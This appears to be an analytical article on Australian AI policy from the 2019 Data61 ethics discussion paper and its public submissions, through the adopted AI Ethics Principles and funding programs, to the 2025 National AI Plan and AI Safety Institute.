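*Gradient Institute's submission to the public consultation* (Caetano and Simpson-Young, 2019) argued that the draft confused values with ways of achieving them. It proposed wellbeing, fairness and autonomy as the three basic values. It described transparency as just one way to check that a system works properly, since people board planes without asking to see how the engines work. The draft didn't include autonomy, so a system that benefited everyone fairly but gave them no choice about using it could have met all eight principles.

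Caetano and Simpson-Young also argued that computers need exact objectives. A developer can't just tell a machine to "be fair", but must decide how much profit or accuracy to give up for how much equality. Dawson and colleagues write that trade-offs are sometimes necessary, so Caetano and Simpson-Young were wrong to say that the draft does not mention this problem, but it gives no procedure for making them. The institute also objected that a low average risk can hide severe harm to a minority. Dawson and colleagues count severe harm to one person as major or critical, but their tables give no way to check how harm is distributed.

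The University of Melbourne supported most of the principles but considered the lack of robustness an important omission. Changing a few pixels in an image can make a machine learning system misclassify it, even when a person would notice no difference, and such systems often fail to detect that a problem is unlike anything in their training data. The university also wanted penalties for breaching any legal requirements in the framework, and a low-cost remedy outside the courts for people treated unfairly by AI systems. It warned that if rules applied only to "AI", companies would be tempted to call their products something else.

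### Threats and regulation

Clarke was the harshest critic. In his *Submission to Department of Industry, Innovation & Science* (2019), he urged the government not to adopt the draft at all. His first objection was that the draft mentioned some threats from AI without analysing them closely enough to address them. He grouped these threats into five categories: giving machines too much autonomy, poor data, unsuitable methods of inference, reasoning that nobody can inspect, and supply chains in which no one takes responsibility.

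Clarke's second objection was that the principles were too narrow. He had combined about 30 sets of AI principles into a list of 50, and found only 12 of them (24%) in the draft, compared with 74% in the European Commission's guidelines. He scored the eight principles without the surrounding text because, he argued, many organisations would read nothing else. That is reasonable, but it gives the draft no credit for tools such as monitoring. The list is also his own, and each item counts equally. In a later article, *The Current AI Push is Naive, Unethical, or Both* (2019), he put the draft at 26% and reported that 13 of 14 sets from governments and non-governmental organisations scored between 8% and 34%. The draft was therefore ordinary by his own measure, which hardly supports his warning that adopting it would make Australia "an international backwater". Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues'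 *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) likewise found the draft principles much like those of other Western countries.

Clarke's third objection, about regulation, is more persuasive. He argued that when an activity may cause serious harm, the people behind it should have to show that it is safe. He thought AI was still too poorly understood for detailed legislation and favoured co-regulation, in which government and industry jointly make and enforce rules. He wanted Data61 to admit that self-regulation was inadequate, but did not expect it to design this system. His later description of the draft as "a plea for a law-free zone" is unfair, because Dawson and colleagues reject a laissez-faire approach and leave room for legal reform. But they say little about which uses of AI need new law, beyond calling for uniform rules on self-driving vehicles.

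### The supporters

The technological sciences academy, ATSE, called the draft "an excellent piece of work". ACOLA's *Submission to the Department of Industry, Innovation and Science consultation* (2019), on behalf of Australia's learned academies, called the principles "a strong framework" and suggested five additions, including public education and advice for organisations buying AI. These endorsements overlap, since ATSE is a member of ACOLA, and Toby Walsh, who had reviewed the draft, was on ACOLA's expert group for AI.

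Other responses mixed praise with criticism. The consumer research centre CPRC commended the research but wanted stronger consumer law alongside the framework. Access Now (2019), a digital rights group, approved of the draft's stance on accountability but objected to the net benefits principle. Even Caetano and Simpson-Young called the draft "a good start". It had collected a wide range of cases and laws, and critics could make many of their objections only because it proposed something specific.

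### The AI Ethics Principles

In November 2019 the department released eight AI Ethics Principles. The table compares them with the draft, using the wording in *Trust and Safety* (2021) for most of the adopted principles.

| Draft | Adopted | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefits | Human, social and environmental wellbeing | Adds society and the environment, with no weighing of benefits against costs |
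| Do no harm | – | No more ban on designing AI to harm or deceive |
| Legal compliance | – | Dropped |
| – | Human-centred values | Respect for human rights, diversity and autonomy |
| – | Reliability and safety | Systems should work reliably for their intended purpose |
| Privacy protection | Privacy protection and security | "Privacy rights" and data security replace "private data" |
| Fairness | Fairness | Adds inclusion and accessibility |
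| Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability | No longer requires telling people what information the system uses |
| Contestability | Contestability | Extends to communities, groups and the environment |
| Accountability | Accountability | Adds human oversight |

Several changes match requests in the submissions. The Gradient Institute's main proposed addition was autonomy, the University of Melbourne's proposed additions included accessibility, and the telecommunications group Communications Alliance had asked for a principle on security, as Computerworld reported. The language also became softer, with "must" in seven of the eight draft principles and "should" in the adopted ones.

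The "reliability and safety" principle was new, but the draft already contained the idea. Its risk tables covered physical harm, its toolkit included monitoring for accuracy, and Dawson and colleagues had noted that Microsoft had a principle with the same name. The new principle partly addresses the University of Melbourne's point about robustness. However, it requires only that a system do what its makers intended, so a system designed to deceive people could satisfy it, though it would have failed the draft's "do no harm" principle.

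Johnston was even less happy with the final version. In a November update to Salinger Privacy's submission, she called the principles "motherhood statements" and complained that the department had responded to criticism of how the draft treated privacy law by removing nearly all discussion of it. The final version's only suggestion for maintaining privacy was to anonymise data, which she considered as simplistic as the draft's reliance on consent.

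The principles are voluntary. National Australia Bank, Commonwealth Bank, Telstra, Microsoft and Flamingo AI agreed to test them, according to Technology Decisions' *Businesses to trial AI ethics principles* (2019). *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021) reports that the industry case studies showed some principles were hard to implement and that buyers and developers of AI have different responsibilities. CSIRO scientists and engineers interviewed for *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021) described tensions between the principles. Their accounts support the Gradient Institute's argument about trade-offs.

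Four years after the consultation, Electronic Frontiers Australia (2023) was still asking the government to replace voluntary principles with regulation. *Exploring the Ethical Concerns in User Reviews of Mental Health Apps* (2026) still referred to the principles, describing them as a complement to existing regulation. Later government guidance covers how to apply them, but they have no penalties of their own.

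### Safety and loss of control

Both 2019 documents define AI as technologies that pursue "defined objectives without explicit guidance from a human being". This definition raises the questions of whether the objectives are the right ones and whether people can step in when they are not, both of which are central to AI safety. In the roadmap, Hajkowicz and colleagues name ceding control to a machine, privacy and opaque systems as problems of trust. They also mention cybercrime that uses AI, but they do not discuss general AI, misaligned goals or catastrophic misuse.

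The discussion paper has more on safety, but it explicitly excludes general AI, meaning AI comparable to human intelligence across many fields. Dawson and colleagues justify this in the introduction by saying that general AI is not likely by 2030, and in the executive summary by saying that it is unlikely "in the coming few decades", which is a much bolder forecast. They also summarise an essay by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on the ethics of AI, but rule its sections on superintelligent machines out of scope.

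Dawson and colleagues treat loss of control as a matter of human oversight. Their main example is a 2010 oil spill in Michigan, where a ruptured pipeline leaked for over 17 hours while operators dismissed the automated system's alarms as a side effect of a planned shutdown. They present the spill as a case of operators trusting automation too much, but it is better evidence that human supervisors can fail. They also list a guideline from a coalition of campaign groups that would oblige organisations to shut down any system that humans can no longer control, but their own principles and tools include nothing similar.

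The discussion paper covers misaligned objectives only as a form of bias. Amazon trained a hiring tool on ten years of job applications, mostly from men, and it learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women". This is a simple case of a misaligned objective, because the tool learned a pattern from its data that Amazon did not want. Caetano and Simpson-Young came closest to making this point when they argued that specifying objectives more accurately makes unintended consequences less likely.

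None of the eight factors in the risk tables covers what a malicious user might do with a system. The grid also has no level above "critical", so a rare chance of one death and a rare chance of thousands can both be rated high risk, and a project with either risk could go ahead after the required reviews.

Dawson and colleagues had a reason to leave out general AI, because the department had commissioned them to help with AI that organisations were already using. Automated decisions were also causing harm without advanced technology. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which Clarke points out was not AI, sent welfare recipients automated debt notices that often greatly overstated what they owed. None of the four main critics objected to leaving out general AI.

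This is a good reason for leaving out superintelligence, but it doesn't justify every gap. Dawson and colleagues set out to cover issues "likely to emerge" as well as current ones, and they knew of research on extreme risks because they summarised an agenda for it from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Systems that fail on unfamiliar inputs or learn the wrong objective were already in use in 2019, so even a framework limited to existing AI needed to deal with them.

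## From the roadmap to national policy and later AI reports

In June 2021, 19 months after the roadmap came out, the government set out its policy in *Australia's AI Action Plan* (Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources, 2021). It promised A$124.1 million in new spending to help businesses adopt AI, train specialists, solve national problems and make AI more responsible.

### Traces of the roadmap in the action plan

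The department cited the roadmap directly in several places. It used the roadmap's definition of AI but softened it, writing that AI works without explicit human guidance only "in some cases". It also repeated the misleading version of the workforce forecast from the roadmap's quick facts, of up to 161,000 "additional" specialists by 2030. It credited Data61 with showing how AI could lower energy costs, improve health and protect the environment.

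Only one program drew on the roadmap's main advice, to specialise. AI Solutions to Build a Stronger Australia would give businesses A$33.7 million in grants to pilot AI projects on national challenges. The department wrote that these challenges would focus on the roadmap's areas of specialisation, which is the best evidence that the roadmap influenced policy. But in the same sentence the department also listed the national research priorities, CSIRO's own missions and the government's manufacturing strategy. Few projects would have fallen outside all four lists, so the lists would have done little to make the program specialise.

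The manufacturing strategy seems to have mattered more. The A$1.5 billion strategy had six priority industries, which the department mentioned again when discussing graduate training and regional grants. The plan's four "capability centres" for smaller businesses were also to specialise, but in applications such as robotics or AI-assisted manufacturing.

Much of the rest of the plan resembles the roadmap without citing it. The department offered measures on most of the roadmap's foundations, including scholarships, a data strategy and a review of privacy law. Almost any national AI plan would have covered these subjects, so the overlap is weak evidence of influence. The department listed its sources as nearly 90 public submissions, a series of workshops and the Techtonic summit, where the minister had launched the roadmap.

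The action plan also left out some of the roadmap's advice. The roadmap called for better digital infrastructure, whereas the plan listed "strong digital infrastructure" among the country's existing advantages. The response to the workforce forecast was small, with government funding for at least 234 AI scholarships, or about one for every 690 workers industry was expected to need. The roadmap had mainly proposed retraining people who already worked in information technology, but the plan's retraining schemes were mostly for general digital skills.

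### What the government paid for

| Program | Promised in 2021 | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Centre and four capability centres | A$53.8 million | The National AI Centre opened; the government cancelled the capability centres in 2023 |
| AI Solutions to Build a Stronger Australia | A$33.7 million | Had not launched by October 2022 |
| Next Generation AI Graduates | A$24.7 million | Began under CSIRO |
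| Catalysing the AI Opportunity in our Regions | A$12 million | Launched in 2022, but had announced no recipients by October |

InnovationAus reported in October 2022 that the government had spent only a third of the A$22 million budgeted for the first year. The program based on the roadmap's specialisations never launched. CSIRO ran the two that did, perhaps because the government could hand them to an existing agency instead of holding a grant competition.

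The new Labor government kept the money in its October 2022 budget. The following May, it ended the *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Capability Centres Grants*, which would have paid up to A$11 million per centre, and redirected the funds, according to the program's official page. *Growing Australia's Critical Technologies Industries*, a budget summary, lists A$101.2 million for quantum technology and AI, including a new program of grants for national challenges. That program seems to revive the 2021 idea, but it started with quantum computing.

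The Department of Industry, Science and Resources put the AI share at A$41.2 million, including A$17 million for a smaller version of the capability centres. How's *AI adoption centres finally unveiled* reports that four "AI Adopt" centres eventually shared A$16.3 million, compared with the A$44 million planned in 2021. Two cover agriculture and one covers medical science, both within the roadmap's fields. But the government chose the industries from the priorities of the National Reconstruction Fund, its investment fund for industry, so the overlap is not evidence of the roadmap's influence.

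### The National AI Centre

The National AI Centre was the action plan's most lasting result. The government set it up within Data61 in late 2021 to coordinate Australia's AI expertise and help smaller businesses adopt the technology. It was something of a compromise between a central institute and the networks the roadmap had preferred, since its job was to connect other organisations.

The National AI Centre also had a small budget. The A$53.8 million in the action plan included A$44 million in grants for the capability centres, which left about A$9.8 million for the National AI Centre over four years. Its two "foundation partners" were the Committee for Economic Development of Australia and Google, which stood to benefit if more businesses bought AI.

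In May 2024 the government decided to move the centre out of CSIRO. iTnews' *Government tables $40m for "safe and responsible" AI* (2024) reports a budget of A$21.6 million over four years, shared between a "reshaped" centre and a new advisory board. The centre joined the industry department on 1 July 2024, according to CSIRO's *The National AI Centre has moved*. CSIRO still worked with the centre on research but no longer ran the main federal body for promoting AI to business.

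### Counting AI in science

While the centre concentrated on business, Data61's foresight group studied how scientists were using AI. *Artificial intelligence for science* (Hajkowicz, Naughtin and colleagues, 2022) drew on The Lens, a database of 249 million scholarly works, narrowed to 155 million peer-reviewed papers, books and conference publications since 1960. It counted a work as AI-related if the title, abstract or keywords contained any of 214 phrases. The phrases came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which had consulted experts. About 3.35 million works, or 2.2%, qualified.

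The share had risen from 1.2% of publications in 2000 to 3.1% in 2017 and 5.7% by September 2022. In 2022 it was 29.5% in computer science, 15.3% in mathematics, 8.3% in neuroscience, 3.5% in medicine and 1.4% in veterinary science.

By 2021 almost all of the 333 detailed research fields had published something on AI, up from 70% in 1980, but the papers were still unevenly spread among them. Hajkowicz and colleagues measured this with a Gini coefficient, which would be 0 if every field published the same number of AI papers and 1 if a single field published them all. The coefficient fell from 0.9 in 1960 to 0.7 in 1980 and then stayed at about that level for four decades, because computer science was increasing its AI output faster than other fields.

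Counting phrases measures how often researchers mention AI, which only approximates how often they use it. The list includes "robot" and "image processing", so it probably catches some papers that few people would call AI research. The team acknowledged that it also misses scientists who use AI so routinely that they don't mention it. The total also depends on which phrases are counted. Bratanova and colleagues later used 337 terms and found 206,160 AI publications worldwide in 2015, whereas the 2022 study found only 159,426 in 2016.

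The evidence that AI improves science is thinner, since it consists of case studies. In one, a CSIRO robot could test 12,000 solar cells in 24 hours, compared with 20 a day by hand. Hajkowicz and colleagues credit "the AI approach" with this 600-fold improvement, but their description suggests that most of it came from automating the tests, and that machine learning separately helped with the analysis. They also cite a review of 62 machine learning models for diagnosing COVID-19 from chest scans, which found none reliable enough for clinical use.

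The report ends with six "pathways" for research organisations:

- better software and hardware
- smaller, carefully prepared datasets in place of ever larger ones
- training for existing staff as well as new recruits
- AI that works alongside scientists, since the team expected it to replace them only rarely
- a more diverse AI workforce
- preparation for ethical rules, which the team thought might turn from voluntary principles into law

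These are sensible but very general, and a laboratory with a limited budget would get little help in choosing between them.

CSIRO's *Landmark report analyses the impact of AI on science* (2022) described the study as a "world-first", although Hajkowicz and colleagues cite several earlier studies that used similar methods. The CSIRO study went beyond these in scale and detail. A version of the analysis later appeared in *Technology in Society* as *Artificial intelligence adoption in the physical sciences, natural sciences, life sciences* (Hajkowicz, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023), which covered 137 million publications up to 2021.

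### Responsible AI in theory and in practice

In June 2023 the National AI Centre released a guide to applying the AI Ethics Principles. It came from the Gradient Institute, which had criticised the draft principles four years earlier. CSIRO's *New report to help business implement responsible AI* (2023) suggests impact assessments, fairness measures, pilot studies and staff training, among other steps. It also says that 82% of Australian businesses believed they were already using AI responsibly.

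That figure came from the Responsible AI Index, a survey for the Gradient Institute in October and November 2022. The 439 respondents all influenced AI strategy at organisations with at least 20 staff that used AI or planned to within a year, so they did not represent Australian business as a whole. They rated their own organisations on 16 statements about responsible AI, then ticked which of 13 practices they had carried out, such as checking algorithms for bias or taking legal advice.

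No practice scored higher than 26%, and all 13 had become less common since the 2021 survey. The share of respondents who gave their organisation 9 or 10 out of 10 for scrutinising suppliers' AI systems rose from 28% to 35%, but the share who said they had reviewed those systems fell from 31% to 25%.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had these results when it briefed its minister in March 2023. Its *Launch of the Responsible AI Index Report by the Gradient Institute* (2023) reported "little change" in overall performance and an encouraging rise in awareness of the principles, but its key points left out the fall in all 13 practices. Officials also planned to use the index to judge the success of government policy. Self-ratings make up three quarters of the index score, so organisations could raise it considerably just by rating themselves more highly.

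The gap remained in 2024, when 78% of organisations believed their systems followed the principles but only 29% had put the necessary practices in place, according to figures that Bratanova and colleagues cite. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024 Executive Summary* (2024) found that 67% of respondents knew of the principles, yet only 6% of the least mature organisations checked suppliers' claims about how their systems performed. The 2025 edition, which the National AI Centre sponsored, follows the government's newer Voluntary AI Safety Standard, so its scores are hard to compare with earlier ones.

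### How many Australian businesses use AI?

Export Finance Australia's *Australia—AI adoption creates benefits and challenges for businesses* reported to exporters that 68% of Australian businesses had already implemented AI, and credited CSIRO for the figure. The figure comes from CSIRO's *Australia's AI ecosystem momentum* (2023), for which the National AI Centre hired the research company Forrester Consulting.

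Forrester surveyed 100 managers with influence over their organisation's AI strategy in November 2022. Of these, 44% had implemented AI without plans to expand it and 24% were expanding or upgrading it, together making up the 68%. Another 23% planned to start within a year, 7% were interested but had no plans, and 2% were cutting back. These figures add up to 100%, so the sample had nobody from an organisation with no interest in AI. It also had nobody from a business with fewer than 50 staff, and 8% of respondents worked for AI companies. Even a random sample of 100 would have had a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

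The definition was also very broad, covering any technology that improves a business by automating tasks, interactions, decisions or data analysis. Respondents reported uses including network monitoring and digitising documents, which many companies were doing with ordinary software.

Forrester also surveyed 100 AI suppliers. In *New report from National AI Centre explores AI adoption by businesses*, CSIRO counted the users and suppliers together as 200 respondents and promised to identify the barriers for "businesses big and small", although the survey of AI users had excluded small businesses.

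Bratanova and colleagues cite three more recent estimates, which differ even more widely:

| Share using AI | Whose use it measures | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 100 managers involved in AI strategy, at organisations with 50 or more staff | November 2022 |
| 37% | Small and medium businesses (National AI Centre and Fifth Quadrant) | December 2024 |
| 52% | Businesses generally (Australian Industry Group) | Published 2024 |
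| 90% | Respondents to a survey on AI deployment (Governance Institute of Australia) | Published 2025 |

Different samples explain the gap between 68% and 37% far better than a real decline, which would mean that AI use fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT came out. The 37% comes from a survey that covered only small and medium businesses and included those uninterested in AI; 40% had no plans to use it yet, and 22% did not know how to. Large companies probably raise the 52%. The 90% most likely reflects who chooses to answer a governance body's survey about deploying AI. Bratanova and colleagues describe the available data as limited and often inconsistent, but do not give the samples or definitions needed to confirm why the figures differ.

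Estimates of AI use can depend greatly on which companies are surveyed. Suppose 95 of every 100 businesses are small, and 30% of small businesses and 70% of large ones use AI. A survey of large businesses would find 70% and a survey of all businesses 32%, and both would be correct. Since most businesses are small, the 37% is probably the best of the four figures for a typical Australian business. None of the four figures shows how heavily a business relies on AI, since using one chatbot might be enough to count.

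Reported success rates are also inconsistent. Bratanova and colleagues cite an estimate that 80% of AI projects never get past the pilot stage, but the AI users in the 2022 Responsible AI Index said about half of their projects reached production.

### The outlook in 2025

The 2019 roadmap emphasised Australian start-ups that adapted or developed their own algorithms. By 2025, according to Bratanova and colleagues, much of Australian AI depended on foundation models (large general-purpose systems trained on vast amounts of data) from companies overseas. They called Australia a developed "AI-taker" and a developing "AI-maker". The Australian foundation models they cited have narrow uses: generating images, interviewing job applicants and interpreting X-rays.

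Much of Australia's dependence on foreign AI models comes from lower investment. Private investment in AI in 2024 was A$0.7 billion in Australia, compared with A$166.4 billion in the United States. Specialising in certain fields, as the roadmap advised, would not remove the dependence, because an Australian tool for mines or hospitals may still run on a foreign model whose owner could raise the price or withdraw access.

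The 2025 report is also bolder about AI's near-term capabilities. Bratanova and colleagues thought it plausible that models with "reasoning capabilities that exceed human comprehension" would arrive within a few years, whereas the 2019 discussion paper had called even AI comparable to humans unlikely for decades. Hajkowicz worked on both. The 2025 prediction is a single sentence at the end of a review of new technology, just before a section on adoption rates. It deserved more discussion, because the AI Ethics Principles require that people be able to explain and contest a model's decisions, which becomes much harder if nobody can follow its reasoning.

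### The National AI Plan and the AI Safety Institute

In December 2025 the government replaced the 2021 approach with the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025). It has three goals: to capture the opportunity through infrastructure, local capability and foreign investment; to spread the benefits through adoption, training and better public services; and to keep Australians safe. The goals don't single out fields of application as the roadmap did.

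Some older ideas survived. In the chapter *Spread the benefits*, the department promises to support lifelong learning and help workers whose jobs may change, which was also a concern in the roadmap. The minister's announcement of the plan includes an "AI Accelerator" funding round of the Cooperative Research Centres program, which pays for joint projects between companies and researchers. The 2021 action plan had relied on the same program, which had already given A$43.7 million to 21 AI projects. Both ideas were common in Australian policy, so they may not have come from CSIRO.

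The chapter on safety, *Keep Australians safe*, deals largely with specific harms. Its measures include enforceable industry codes under the Online Safety Act, criminal penalties for non-consensual deepfakes and possible restrictions on "nudify" apps, which produce fake naked images of people. The government was also setting up an AI Safety Institute within the industry department, with A$29.9 million in funding, according to Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025). The entire AI package in the 2018 budget, which paid for the roadmap, was coincidentally the same amount. Neither of the 2019 documents had proposed a safety institute.

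The government had meanwhile abandoned the permanent advisory board from the 2024 budget, which was meant to provide independent advice from academia, industry and civil society. The department now houses both the National AI Centre, which encourages businesses to use AI, and the institute responsible for AI safety. An outside board might have been useful if those two jobs conflicted.

CSIRO runs neither body, and the National AI Plan's citation names only the department. In late 2026, CSIRO's clearest link to national AI policy is as a source of evidence. The National AI Centre still publishes the report by Bratanova and colleagues and credits CSIRO as its partner.
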